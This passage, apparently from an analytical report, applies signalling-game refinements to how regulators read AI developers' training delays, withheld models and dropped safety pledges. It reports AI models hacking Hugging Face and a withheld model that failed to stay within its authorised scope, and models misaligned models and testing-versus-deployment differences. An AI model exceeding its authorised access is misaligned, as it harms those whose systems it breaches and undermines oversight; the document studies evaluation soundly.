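The same thing can happen with delays. In an invented extension of the running example, a developer can delay by one month or by six. The short delay lowers the cautious type's payoff by 1 and the opportunist's by 2, as before, while the long delay lowers them by 1.5 and 5. Developers expect a short delay to earn trust, worth 4, and a long one to earn an exemption from inspection, worth 6. A cautious developer would therefore expect a net payoff of 3 from the short delay and 4.5 from the long one, while an opportunist would expect 2 and 1. Only opportunists would then choose the short delay, even though the cautious type has the lower threshold for choosing it when the only alternative is keeping to schedule. A regulator should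 ask whether a cautious developer would have made a larger gesture before counting a modest one as evidence of caution.

The other reason is that divinity lets the sender expect only responses that are best for the observer under a single belief. In the example, the employer would offer an employee with a doctorate a junior job if the chance that the employee was good were at most 1/3, and a senior job if it were at least 2/3. No single belief makes both jobs best, so divinity doesn't let the employee be unsure which of the two the employer will offer. But an employee who doesn't know what the employer thinks of doctorates could reasonably be unsure. Battigalli and Catonini argue that a sender that deliberately departs from an equilibrium evidently doesn't expect the equilibrium response to that departure. The equilibrium therefore can't be the reason the sender is certain of the observer's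 belief.

Neither difference affects the original running example. It has only one unexpected action, and any mixture of trust and inspection is a best response when the observer's belief is one half. The observer must still assign a probability of at least 0.3 to a delaying developer being cautious.

Battigalli and Catonini require an observer whose theory can explain two actions to use it for both. A 1990 proposal by Sobel, Stole and Zapater does not require this. Under their proposal, a regulator could explain a delay in March by supposing that cautious developers would have delayed in April, and explain a delay in April by supposing that they would have delayed in March. The regulator could then attribute every delay to an opportunist, although the two explanations contradict each other.

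### Learning what an unexpected action means

In Fudenberg and He's learning model, described earlier, observers learn from experience which types take unusual actions. A sender sees only the response to the action it takes, so it learns nothing about how observers would respond to other actions. A patient sender with a long career ahead therefore has reason to try actions that might turn out well, even at a short-term loss.

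Types differ in how much they experiment. Suppose that, for any sensible strategy the observer might follow, whenever an action is at least as good as any other for type A, it is strictly the best for type B. Type B will then try the action at least as often as type A, so observers who see the action should not lower the odds of B relative to A. In the running example, the cautious type has a lower threshold than the opportunist, however often the observer trusts punctual developers. The cautious type therefore experiments at least as often, and after a delay the observer should assign a probability of at least 0.3 to the developer being cautious.

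The observer's decision depends on how much more often the cautious type experiments. If cautious developers delay 4 per cent of their runs as an experiment and opportunists 2 per cent, the probability that a developer that delays is cautious is

0.3 × 0.04 / (0.3 × 0.04 + 0.7 × 0.02) ≈ 0.46

and the observer inspects. If cautious developers experiment with 6 per cent of their runs, the probability is 0.56 and the observer trusts. These rates are invented, and Fudenberg and He's condition gives only their order. A regulator would need records to estimate their size.

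Fudenberg and He show that, if observers strictly prefer the responses they give to the usual actions, every outcome that lasts passes a test stricter than the intuitive criterion but weaker than divinity. They also give a sufficient condition for an outcome to last. Any outcome that meets this condition is universally divine, but in some games no equilibrium meets it. Learning therefore gives good support to the intuitive criterion and some support to divinity's rule about odds, but they do not show that a lasting outcome must be universally divine. Fudenberg and He assume less reasoning than Battigalli and Catonini do. The players in their model know each other's payoffs and expect each other to act rationally, but they do no further rounds of reasoning, because Fudenberg and He doubt that people go through them.

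Observers can learn less from experience when senders know the observers' payoffs. A sender that knows what the observer wants won't try an action in the hope of a response the observer would never choose. In one of Fudenberg and He's games, informed senders therefore never try a certain action, and observers can keep any belief about which type would take it. When senders don't know the observer's payoffs, one type tries that action much more often than the other, and observers learn from the difference. A regulator legally barred from relaxing its inspections is like the observer facing informed senders. Developers know that delaying won't bring lighter oversight, so the regulator never learns which of them would have delayed in the hope of getting it.

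### Harmful actions taken by accident

In game theory, a "tremble" is a small probability that a player takes an action other than its best one. In *Player-Compatible Equilibrium* (2017), Fudenberg and He interpret trembles as deliberate experiments, but older refinements treat them as mistakes. Reinhard Selten's trembling-hand perfect equilibrium (1975) allows any small probability of each mistake. Roger Myerson's proper equilibrium requires a mistake that reduces a player's payoff more to be far less likely than one that reduces it less.

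Proper equilibrium restricts how likely one player's mistakes are relative to each other, but not how likely one type's mistakes are relative to another type's. As Fudenberg and He explain, if each type counts as a separate player, proper equilibrium therefore adds nothing to perfect Bayesian equilibrium in a signalling game with only two possible actions. To judge which type is more likely to have made a particular mistake, an observer has to find out how often each type makes it.

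An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose 5 per cent of AI models are misaligned, meaning that they pursue aims their developers did not intend. A misaligned model takes a certain harmful action in 10 per cent of cases. An aligned model never wants to take it but does so by accident in 2 per cent, perhaps because it misreads an instruction. After one harmful action, Bayes' rule gives

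p(misaligned | harmful action) = 0.05 × 0.10 / (0.05 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.02) = 0.005 / 0.024 ≈ 0.21

Out of 10,000 models that each face one case, 50 misaligned models and 190 aligned ones take the harmful action. If an aligned model could not gain from the action under any response and a misaligned one could, the intuitive criterion requires the observer to be certain that any model taking the action is misaligned. An evaluator that followed this criterion would be wrong about 190 of the 240 models it judged misaligned, or nearly four in five.

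The answer depends heavily on the accident rate.

| Accident rate among aligned models | Probability that the model is misaligned |
|---|---|
| 2% | 0.21 |
| 0.5% | 0.51 |
| 0.1% | 0.84 |
| 0.01% | 0.98 |

Near-certainty that a harmful action came from a misaligned model is reasonable only if accidents are rare even compared with misaligned models, which are themselves uncommon. Aligned models are so numerous that an accident rate of 0.5 per cent would make them responsible for about half of all harmful actions.

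More evidence from the same model can help. If it takes the harmful action in two independent cases, the probability that it is misaligned rises to 0.57, and after three it is 0.87. The cases must be truly independent, though. An ambiguous instruction that misled an aligned model once will probably mislead it again, so a second harmful action in the same case says little about the model's aims. The evaluator would learn more by rewriting the instruction. (The calculation also assumes that the model behaves in tests as it does elsewhere.)

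Accidents also weaken the inference from a delayed training run. If cautious developers and opportunists have accidental delays equally often, an accidental delay leaves the observer's belief at 0.3, however rare such delays are. For accidents alone to raise that belief to 0.9, cautious developers would need to have accidental delays 21 times as often as opportunists.

A regulator may suspect that some surprising delays are deliberate and others accidental. Suppose it accepts D1's conclusion that a deliberate delay comes from a cautious developer, and let d be the share of surprising delays that are deliberate. Its belief that the developer is cautious should then be

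d × 1 + (1 − d) × 0.3

If one surprising delay in five is deliberate, this gives 0.44, so the regulator should inspect. It should trust the developer only if d is above 2/7, or about 0.29. Evidence about how the delay came about, such as minutes of the meeting that approved it, could therefore matter more than a better estimate of the delay's cost.

### Laboratory tests of the refinements

Banks, Camerer and Porter (1990), in *An Experimental Analysis of Nash Refinements in Signaling Games*, tested whether people play the equilibria that the refinements select. They ran 13 sessions with students from three American universities and technical staff from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. In each round, a computer network divided six people into three anonymous pairs. The sender learned which of two equally likely types it was and chose one of three messages. The receiver saw the message and chose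 one of three responses. Participants usually played each game for ten rounds, with new random pairs each round. They earned 25 cents a point, less a fixed deduction, for an average of about $20 in a two-hour session.

Two of the games had a single equilibrium. The other six each had two pooling equilibria, one that passed a stricter test and one that passed only the next weaker test. In the first of these six, the stricter test was perfect Bayesian equilibrium and the weaker was Nash equilibrium, which also allows threats that would not be worth carrying out under any belief. The table shows the percentage of outcomes of each kind in rounds six to ten.

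| Tests compared | Passes the stricter test | Passes only the weaker test | Neither equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect Bayesian and Nash equilibrium | 73 | 22 | 5 |
| Intuitive criterion and perfect Bayesian equilibrium | 68 | 3 | 29 |
| Divinity and intuitive criterion | 43 | 10 | 47 |
| Universal divinity and divinity | 37 | 32 | 31 |
| Never a weak best response and universal divinity | 20 | 43 | 37 |
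| Strategic stability and never a weak best response | 56 | 6 | 38 |

Banks and colleagues found no refinement that predicted well in every game, and they warn against concluding that people follow the refinements as far as divinity and then stop. An equilibrium that passes a stricter test also passes all the weaker ones, so both equilibria in the third game satisfy the intuitive criterion. Together they account for only 53 per cent of outcomes there, while the one intuitive equilibrium in the second game accounts for 68 per cent. Strategic stability predicts well in the last game, but the other five games also had a stable equilibrium, and in three of them people played it less than half the time.

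More practice helped in some games. When one group played the second game for 20 rounds, every outcome in the last ten rounds was the intuitive equilibrium. But in a 20-round session of the game that tests universal divinity, only 23 per cent of outcomes in the last ten rounds were the universally divine equilibrium, and 47 per cent were its rival.

The payoffs in that game suggest a reason. Both types get 3 in the equilibrium that universal divinity rejects and only 2 in the one it selects. In the rejected equilibrium, one type would send the unexpected message if it had at least a 1/3 chance of getting the response senders like best, while the other would need at least a 1/2 chance. Under universal divinity, the receiver therefore attributes the message to the type that needs the smaller chance, and should give that response. Both types would then want to send the message, but if both did,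 the receiver would do better with a response that leaves each of them with 2. Stiglitz's objection from the previous section applies here, and the participants may have sensed the problem or run into it.

The senders' choices still partly support the comparison of thresholds. In rounds six to ten, 71 per cent of the readier type sent the message, compared with 37 per cent of the other type. Since the types were equally common, about two in three of these messages came from the readier type. A receiver following divinity's rule about odds would have done well, but one that was certain of the readier type, as universal divinity requires, would have been wrong about one time in three. By then the message was no longer a surprise, so these figures don't show what the first receiver to see it should have believed.

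Receivers mostly behaved as the theory assumes. They rarely chose a response when another would have earned them more whatever the sender's type, and they usually gave the equilibrium response to an equilibrium message. Banks and colleagues attribute most departures from equilibrium to the senders. In seven of the eight games, theory predicted that both types would send the same message, but the two types often sent different ones, usually preferring the message from the equilibrium that paid their own type more. Departures by senders are more of a problem for a regulator than departures by receivers, because a regulator using the tests infers the sender's type by assuming that the sender behaves as theory predicts.

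Banks and colleagues also tested whether senders were following a simpler rule, either choosing the message with the best worst-case payoff or treating all responses as equally likely. Neither rule explained the departures from equilibrium well. But when both rules and the equilibrium predicted the same message, senders chose it more than 80 per cent of the time. Banks and colleagues therefore advise theorists to check whether an equilibrium matches the predictions of such rules, since people are then more likely to play it.

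In the running example, both rules favour keeping to schedule. The worst payoff from a delay is −1 for the cautious type and −2 for the opportunist, while the worst payoff from keeping to schedule is 0 for either type. If trust and inspection seem equally likely, the expected payoff from keeping to schedule is 2, while the expected payoff from a delay is 1 for the cautious type and 0 for the opportunist. Developers with little experience of the regulator could therefore easily settle into the pooling equilibrium that D1 rejects, and a regulator should not expect that equilibrium to break down just because it fails a refinement.

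Jordi Brandts and Charles Holt used the beer-quiche game to test equilibrium dominance, the idea behind the intuitive criterion. Banks and colleagues report that senders of different types also chose different messages in that experiment. They cite it among the studies in which simple refinements, such as the intuitive criterion, predicted behavior fairly well. They suggest a harder test, using games in which the intuitive criterion conflicts with other plausible ways of deciding.

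### Language models as senders

There seems to be no good experiment from 2025 or 2026 in which language models play signalling games designed to distinguish between refinements. The closest work uses other kinds of game. In *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026), models from four developers exchange numerical messages while playing games such as the prisoner's dilemma, but neither player has a hidden type for the messages to reveal.

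*Information Bargaining* (2025) comes closer, because its sender has private information. It uses Bayesian persuasion, a game in which the sender commits in advance to a rule for what it will reveal. Before their main tests, the researchers checked five models in 62 settings for which theory already gave an answer. Only OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1 matched the theory closely enough to use. Both date from the first half of 2025, and newer models might do better, but the result shows that an evaluator can't simply assume a language model plays as theory predicts.

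How well a model fits the theory may also depend on the game. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reviews fifteen studies that compare language models with people in strategic games. In one study of the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or refuses, models with stronger reasoning played closer to the theoretical solution than to the way people play. Another study found that models did well in games that reward self-interest but poorly in games that require coordination. A sender in a signalling game must both pursue its own interest and anticipate how the observer will interpret its action, so neither finding shows how a model would play in that role. Researchers could test this by repeating Banks and colleagues' eight games with language models as senders, over enough rounds to measure how often each type sends each message.

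## Reading a developer's delay, withheld model or dropped pledge

Experimenters can have students repeat a decision for twenty rounds, but a regulator can't make an AI company do the same. It has to estimate from one delay what the company gave up and what it hoped to get in return. Political scientists face the same problem when a state promises not to attack. They sort costly signals by when the sender incurs the cost and whether its later conduct changes the amount.

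### Four kinds of costly signal

James Fearon distinguished the first two kinds in 1997. A state ties its hands by making a promise it would suffer for breaking, such as a public pledge that voters and other governments would hold it to. It sinks costs by bearing them at once, whatever it does later. Mobilising troops does some of both, since it uses up money immediately and changes what the state would gain or lose by fighting. Kai Quek later added two more kinds. Instalment costs fall due in the future whatever the sender does, like the upkeep of a military base abroad. The sender bears reducible costs up front but can recover part of them by acting as it signalled. For example, a state that builds bomb shelters to show it is ready for war recovers some of the expense if war comes.

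| Signal | When the sender pays | Does later conduct change the amount? | Example from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test models |
| Sunk costs | Now | No | Building facilities for testing |
| Instalment costs | Later | No | Continuing verification of AI systems |
| Reducible costs | Now | Yes, it can recover some | Investing in models that are easier to interpret |

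The examples come from *Decoding Intentions*, the 2023 report in which CSET applied the four kinds of costly signal to AI. One case study covers companies that develop and release language models, including Anthropic, which held back an early version of Claude until after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The report treats this as a costly signal of restraint, specifically an instalment cost, because Anthropic accepted a loss of future revenue.

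A company that cared little about safety might also have waited to release its model, because the product was unfinished or it lacked the chips to serve customers. An observer therefore still has to compare what each type of company would have lost by waiting.

### Restrained and aggressive states

*Demonstrating Restraint* makes that comparison formally, in four games that differ only in who pays what and when.

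1. Chance makes State A restrained or aggressive. State A knows which it is and chooses a signal of size m.
2. State B sees the signal. It either attacks at once, to stop State A from acquiring powerful AI, or holds off. A war costs each side c.
3. If State B held off, State A gains a decisive advantage over it and can exploit that advantage or leave it unused.

State A gains V from exploiting its advantage if it is aggressive, and nothing if it is restrained. State B loses L if State A exploits the advantage, and L is larger than c, so State B would rather fight now than be dominated later. If State A doesn't use its advantage, both sides get 0, apart from any cost of signalling.

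Suppose first that State A ties its hands, so that it loses m only if it exploits its advantage. If m is at least V, even an aggressive state has no reason to exploit the advantage. There is then a pooling equilibrium in which both types make and keep the promise, so State B holds off even though it learns nothing about State A's type.

This equilibrium requires that State B would attack if State A took the off-path action of refusing to promise. The tests from earlier sections support that threat, because a restrained state already gets 0 and could get no more by refusing, while an aggressive one could get V if State B held off. Under D1, State B therefore infers from a refusal that State A is aggressive.

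The promise can't separate the types, though. If only restrained states promised, State B would trust any state that did. An aggressive state would then promise too, because at worst it would keep its word and get 0, which is better than a war. Separation becomes possible only if the aggressive state also loses something, r, by leaving its advantage unused, perhaps because it fears that a rival will catch up. The conditions are

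r ≥ c and m ≥ V + c

If, for illustration, war costs 2 and the gain from domination is 6, the penalty for breaking the promise must be at least 8, and the aggressive state must lose at least 2 by holding back. It would then rather fight immediately than bind itself, which is a strong assumption about any state.

Sunk costs do worse because an aggressive state gains more from the signal than a restrained one does. A restrained state gains only peace, so it will accept a sunk cost of at most c. An aggressive state gains peace and a chance to dominate, so it will accept up to V + c. In the example these limits are 2 and 8, so any sacrifice large enough to deter the aggressive state would also deter the restrained one. Instalment costs fail for the same reason. Adding r doesn't help with either kind of cost, because neither changes what an aggressive state prefers to do once it has the advantage.

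Under D1, a sunk cost can even count as evidence against the sender. Suppose State B would otherwise attack, and State A unexpectedly makes a sacrifice of 1. A restrained state would do this only if it expected at least a 1/2 chance that State B would then hold off, while an aggressive state would need only a 1/8 chance. State B would therefore conclude that State A is aggressive, because an aggressive state has more to gain from being trusted.

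Reducible costs work under the same conditions as tied hands. State A could, for example, place assets in escrow and get them back only if it doesn't use its advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* rates this among the more promising costly signals because it doesn't depend on voters punishing a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign rival. But the assets would have to be worth more than domination, and a sum that looks enormous today may seem trivial to a state with powerful AI.

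All these results also assume that State A's type stays fixed. If a restrained state will turn aggressive with probability p before it gains its advantage, State B expects to lose pL by holding off, so it does so only if p ≤ c/L. With c at 2 and L at 10, a 21 per cent chance that State A will turn aggressive is enough to cause the war, even if its original signal was sincere.

### From states to companies

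*Demonstrating Restraint* focuses on governments, partly because they might acquire AI from companies and partly because rivals may not distinguish a government from its country's companies. Chinese military researchers, for example, treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, which built the Go-playing program AlphaGo, as an extension of American power. A company that delays a training run may therefore unintentionally send foreign governments a signal on its country's behalf.

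The game changes in two ways when the observer is a domestic regulator. First, a company remains subject to courts, customers and employees after it builds a powerful model, at least for the near future, so the penalty for breaking a promise still applies when it is needed. Second, a regulator that doesn't trust the developer can inspect it, which is far less damaging than a war. The regulator can therefore demand better evidence, and a developer has less to fear if it fails to provide it.

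The result on sunk costs applies only partly here. It assumes that the signal lowers both types' payoffs equally, but in the running example a delay lowers the cautious developer's payoff by 1 and the opportunist's by 2. A sunk cost can separate the types when it differs between them, but with the values above, the restrained sender would have to lose no more than 2 and the aggressive sender at least 8.

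Companies change type too, when executives leave or shareholders gain influence. Suppose a regulator believes with probability 0.6 that a developer is cautious, and trusts it only if the probability that it will be cautious when it deploys its next model is at least 0.5. If a cautious developer will turn opportunist by then with probability p, the regulator needs 0.6 × (1 − p) to be at least 0.5, so p can't exceed 1/6.

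### Anthropic postpones pretraining

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay of this kind on 30 November 2026 in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Pretraining, the first stage of building a model, would begin in January instead of November, at least six weeks later. The LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage on the delay in full. Amodei wrote that the company mainly wanted time to protect its model weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a model, and to improve the next model's alignment. He added that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the decision.

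Anthropic will delay training its latest model further if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report on WPXI. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, a CNN report on Scripps News, adds that the company was moving technical staff to safety work and had paused the general release of new frontier models. It would also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on future ones.

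Besides the cautious company and the opportunist, the regulator's list of types should include a developer that would have started in January anyway, like the one without chips in the running example. In 2024 Anthropic delayed its Opus 3.5 model without giving a new release date, as The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline* reported, and Amodei gave no safety reason for the delay.

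### Whether anyone should have been surprised

Anthropic's share prospectus of 26 October disclosed a delay of more than a month in pretraining a new base model, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). Five weeks later, Axios presented the delay as a revelation in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). The CEO's essay added the dates and put more emphasis on alignment. An observer should therefore compare the delay with what they expected before 26 October.

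There had been hints by then. In September, Anthropic's chief executive had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers must improve their models more slowly. OpenAI had already paused some training that year after its models hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But the only step Anthropic had committed to taking on its own was to give outside evaluators access like an employee's. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the company would not do the rest unless its rivals did too.

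A delay by Anthropic alone was therefore somewhat surprising but not a zero-probability event, so the regulator can use Bayes' rule if it can estimate how often each type would have delayed. D1 and divinity can at most suggest which type would have delayed more often.

### What six weeks cost

Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives a much smaller estimate in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). His group's model estimates a median delay of only two or three days in the arrival of dangerous capabilities, because research continues while pretraining waits. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. If Anthropic kept up the 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress, the model estimates a median delay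 of about two weeks in the full automation of AI research.

The two estimates are compatible, because a company can lose six weeks on its next product while its research hardly slows. Amodei's figure is more useful to a regulator judging how much the company sacrificed, and Lifland's for judging how much safer the delay made people.

Even the commercial loss is uncertain. Anthropic warned investors that pauses in training could delay revenue and let competitors get ahead. But *Same Song, New Ticker*, on the software blog Tech Trenches, points out that the company released its Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 models on 9 November, so customers still had something new to buy. Mowshowitz counted $131 billion in hand before the listing, so a few weeks' lost revenue would probably not have threatened the company.

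The regulator needs to know how the loss differs between types, and the record contains even less evidence on this. An opportunist would also want better protection for model weights, because it keeps out thieves who would sell or copy Anthropic's main asset. An opportunist also has reason to fear accidents. Anthropic warned in its prospectus, as reported in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, that a serious incident at any frontier developer could bring a public backlash and regulation that would hurt its business. Both considerations reduce what an opportunist would have lost by waiting.

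The cautious type may lose more by holding back than the running example assumes. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, imagines a developer that puts the chance of a good outcome at about 80 per cent if it leads the race and 60 per cent if a rival does. Such a developer would be reluctant to stop alone because it cares about safety. Amodei's argument has the same form. He wants companies to copy each other's safety practices, and he says this works better if the company setting the example is ahead.

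Suppose a cautious developer loses 3 instead of 1 by falling behind, and trust is still worth 4. It will then delay only if its chance of being trusted is at least 3/4, while the opportunist still needs only 1/2. Under D1, the regulator would attribute the delay to the opportunist, and under divinity it could not become more confident that the developer was cautious. The inference thus reverses with a change in the loss from falling behind, which nobody outside the company has measured and its executives may disagree about.

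### What trust was worth after the listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, after an offering that raised a record $81 billion. Scripps News reported that the company's value reached $2 trillion on the first day and then settled at around $1.3 trillion. WPXI reported that the shares closed 15.9 per cent higher on the day of the essay. At a value of $1.3 trillion, that rise is roughly $200 billion, so if the essay accounted for even a hundredth of it, announcing the delay was worth about $2 billion to shareholders.

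Nobody can say what the true fraction was. As Tech Trenches notes, the index company MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at that day's close, which forced some funds to buy the shares. Anthropic also couldn't have known in October that the market would react well to the news. It had listed the delay among the risks to its business, and a company about to sell shares doesn't usually expect to gain by telling buyers it is behind schedule. Companies must disclose such risks before they sell shares, so the October disclosure is weak evidence that Anthropic wanted to look careful. The essay is better evidence because it was voluntary.

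Trust could also help the company influence regulation and recruit staff. Amodei proposed a law that would require testing, outside evaluators and waiting periods for frontier developers. Tech Trenches objects that a company with $81 billion in new capital can meet those requirements more easily than a smaller rival. Amodei also writes that many employees joined because of some responsible practice the company was known for. A cautious developer would value both the law and the recruits, so neither benefit is evidence of an opportunist.

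A large reward makes a delay less informative, even when both types value the reward equally. If trust is worth 40 to each type instead of 4, the cautious type will delay for a chance of trust as low as 2.5 per cent, and the opportunist for one as low as 5 per cent. D1 still requires the observer to be certain that a developer that delays is cautious. But if developers expect a chance of trust that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, as in an earlier calculation, nearly all developers of both types will delay. The probability that a developer that delays is cautious is then 0.31, up from 0.30 before the delay. An observer that thinks the listing made trust very valuable should therefore infer little from the delay, whichever type it would otherwise take the delay to indicate.

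The listing may also have changed the company itself. Anthropic now has to manage investors' expectations, which could push it towards the opportunist type. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as leaving the founders largely in control through a special class of shares. That makes a sudden change less likely, though the founders could still change their minds.

### What outsiders could check

Tech Trenches asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know that the delay had happened. Outsiders didn't see the original schedule and won't see the run begin, and the company decides for itself when its security and alignment are good enough. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, Archimedes, wonders whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the following weeks on later stages of training anyway.

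There are some checks against a faked delay. Tech Trenches accepts that something really moved, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. A third commenter, Jacob Young, expects that an employee would expose a fake pause. Amodei says that embedded evaluators have begun work, and they might be able to look at the original schedule. The evaluation group METR already had this kind of access at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, although its report, published on 5 November, was about the speed of the company's progress.

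How much a developer expects to lose by faking a delay depends on the risk of exposure. Suppose the opportunist in the running example can announce a delay while training on schedule. It avoids the loss of 2 from a real delay, but has a one in five chance of being exposed, which would lower its payoff by 5. Its expected loss is then 1, the same as the cautious type's loss from really delaying. Both types now need the same chance of being trusted to make the announcement worthwhile, so D1 and divinity no longer give any reason to think the sender is cautious. If the chance of exposure were one in two, the expected loss from faking would be 2.5. The opportunist would then do better to really delay and lose 2, and the original comparison would apply again.

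In the terms used for signalling between states, the lost weeks are a sunk cost. The announcement ties Anthropic's hands to the extent that someone could catch it starting early. The January date ties them much less, because the company can start then by declaring itself satisfied.

### The critics' reading and the company's

Amodei presents the delay as the latest of many times Anthropic gave up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. His earlier example is a model called Mythos, which the company held back from February to June 2026. He wrote in October that this had probably sacrificed a good part of a several-month lead.

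Tech Trenches sees a pattern of warnings that coincide with product launches and financing, but admits it can't prove the timing was deliberate. The pattern is weak evidence. Anthropic released a model on 22 September, filed its prospectus on 26 October, released two more models on 9 November and listed on 19 November. Every day in that period was within 17 days of one of those events, so almost anything the company published then would have looked well timed.

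Critics voiced this suspicion before the delay. In *No, Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI development*, published in June, Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI companies, dismissed an earlier Anthropic statement about slowing down as rhetoric that required no sacrifice and was timed for the share sale. In 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused the company of spreading fear so that it could shape regulation. Reed Albergotti reported that attack in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (2025) and judged that Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark weren't faking their concern. Even if he is right, a sincere executive may still choose the precautions that require the least sacrifice.

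Mowshowitz holds in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interest and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes force its decisions in ways that aren't obvious from outside, which is much the same uncertainty the regulator faces.

In the running example, the observer begins with a probability of 0.3 that Anthropic is cautious. It should trust the company only if a cautious company is at least 2.3 times as likely to delay as an opportunist. Suppose that 25 per cent of cautious companies in Anthropic's position would have delayed, and 10 per cent of opportunists. The probability of caution rises to 0.52, and the observer trusts Anthropic. If 12 per cent of opportunists would have delayed, the probability rises only to 0.47, and the observer inspects. A difference of two percentage points in one rate changes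 the decision, and nobody can estimate these rates that precisely. The following facts would narrow the estimates.

| Unknown fact | What would favour caution | What would weaken the inference |
|---|---|---|
| The state of the project in November | Chips and data were ready for the run | The run could not have started before January |
| Use of the chips during the delay | Safety work, or none | Work on products that were already due |
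| Conduct in January | A further delay after the company misses its own standard | A start on schedule with no published standard |
| Response to a stronger rival model | The delay continues | The run starts early |
| Internal forecasts from October | Managers expected investors or customers to react badly | Managers expected the delay to win favour |

The last row matters most for the tests, because they depend on what the sender expected when it acted. From the public record, the regulator can't tell whether the cautious type or the opportunist would have lost more from the delay, and it can't usefully estimate what trust was worth to either. Without those inputs, neither test shows which way the regulator should revise its belief. It should stay close to its earlier belief about Anthropic and ask to see the original schedule.

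### A withheld model and a dropped pledge

Two months before Amodei's essay, OpenAI stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* dates the decision to 28 September and attributes it to safety concerns among OpenAI's researchers. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

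Outsiders can check that a company has withheld a model more easily than that it has postponed a training run, because they can see that a planned product hasn't appeared. They can't see whether the company still uses the model internally. The cost is also clearer, because OpenAI had already built the model and gave up the sales. Yet outsiders can infer little about OpenAI's type from the decision, because an opportunist would also withhold a model that might break into other companies' systems, especially after the trouble over Hugging Face. The private information here is a test result, so the decision is a reason to examine the model more closely, not to relax oversight.

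Anthropic had promised in its safety policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company removed that promise in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. An opportunist would want to drop such a promise because keeping it might cost money. A cautious developer that considered its rivals reckless might also drop it, for the reason RogerDearnaley gives. The removal therefore doesn't identify the developer's type any better than the delay does.

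Dropping the pledge does show how weakly it bound Anthropic. A pledge binds a company only if breaking it has serious consequences, and a company that can rewrite its own policy may be able to avoid most of them. There was a smaller precedent in 2025, when Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had released a model without first defining its next level of safeguards in full, as it had committed to do in 2023. Anthropic replied that a later version of the policy had replaced the one containing that commitment. Nine months after Anthropic dropped the pause pledge, investors bought a record amount of its shares, so any damage to its reputation did not keep them away.

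Anthropic has revised its commitments before, so observers have less reason to rely on anything it says about January. But once the pledge was gone, the company's policy no longer required it to pause while rivals were close behind, and Amodei says they were. If he is right, and if the run could have started in November, Anthropic delayed a run that its own policy allowed.

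## Reading a developer's warnings, disclosures and silence

A delay requires some sacrifice from a developer, but much of what developers tell a regulator requires almost none. They announce that they are careful, warn of dangers ahead and publish some of their test results. The regulator has to decide how much of this to believe and what to infer from the results they left unpublished.

### Announcements that cost nothing

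In the running example, an announcement of caution leaves the observer's belief at 0.3 because an opportunist would make it too. *Issues in Communication Game* explains that cheap talk can be informative only if the sender's preferred response depends on its type.

An invented example shows when a regulator can believe what a developer says. The developer knows whether its new model is dangerous, while the regulator puts the probability of danger at 0.2. A developer with a dangerous model would gain 2 from an inspection, because inspectors would help contain the model, but a developer with a safe model would lose 1. The regulator gains 1 by inspecting a dangerous model and loses 1 by inspecting a safe one. If only developers with dangerous models ask for inspectors, the regulator can infer danger from a request, and neither type of developer gains by imitating the other.

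There is also an equilibrium in which the regulator ignores all such requests and nobody makes one. If a developer unexpectedly asks for inspectors, only one with a dangerous model seems to have a reason to ask, but the intuitive criterion, divinity and D1 don't require the regulator to conclude that the model is dangerous. As before, these refinements can't rule out such an equilibrium when a message doesn't directly affect the sender's payoff and the observer may ignore it.

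Joseph Farrell proposed a test for this case, which he called neologism-proofness. The observer should believe a new message if the types it describes, and no others, would gain from being believed. A request for inspectors meets this condition, so the equilibrium in which the regulator ignores requests fails the test. An announcement of caution does not meet it, since an opportunist would also gain from being believed. The test can be too strict. *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games* gives a cheap-talk game whose only equilibrium, in which the observer ignores every message, fails the test.

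Even when every type wants the same response, messages become partly informative if sending them lowers one type's payoff very slightly more than another's, as *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) shows for reassuring messages in a conflict. Suppose that announcing caution lowers a cautious developer's payoff by 0.01 and an opportunist's by 0.02, perhaps because the opportunist has to invent the supporting details. Their response thresholds are then 0.0025 and 0.005, so D1 requires the observer to be certain that a developer making the announcement is cautious, as it did after a delay that lowered payoffs a hundred times as much. In the equilibrium where opportunists sometimes imitate, the announcement raises the observer's belief to 0.5, as the delay did. But the observer can trust only one announcement in 200, because trusting more would lead every opportunist to make one, and the cautious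 developer gains only 0.01 on average.

### Warnings between rivals

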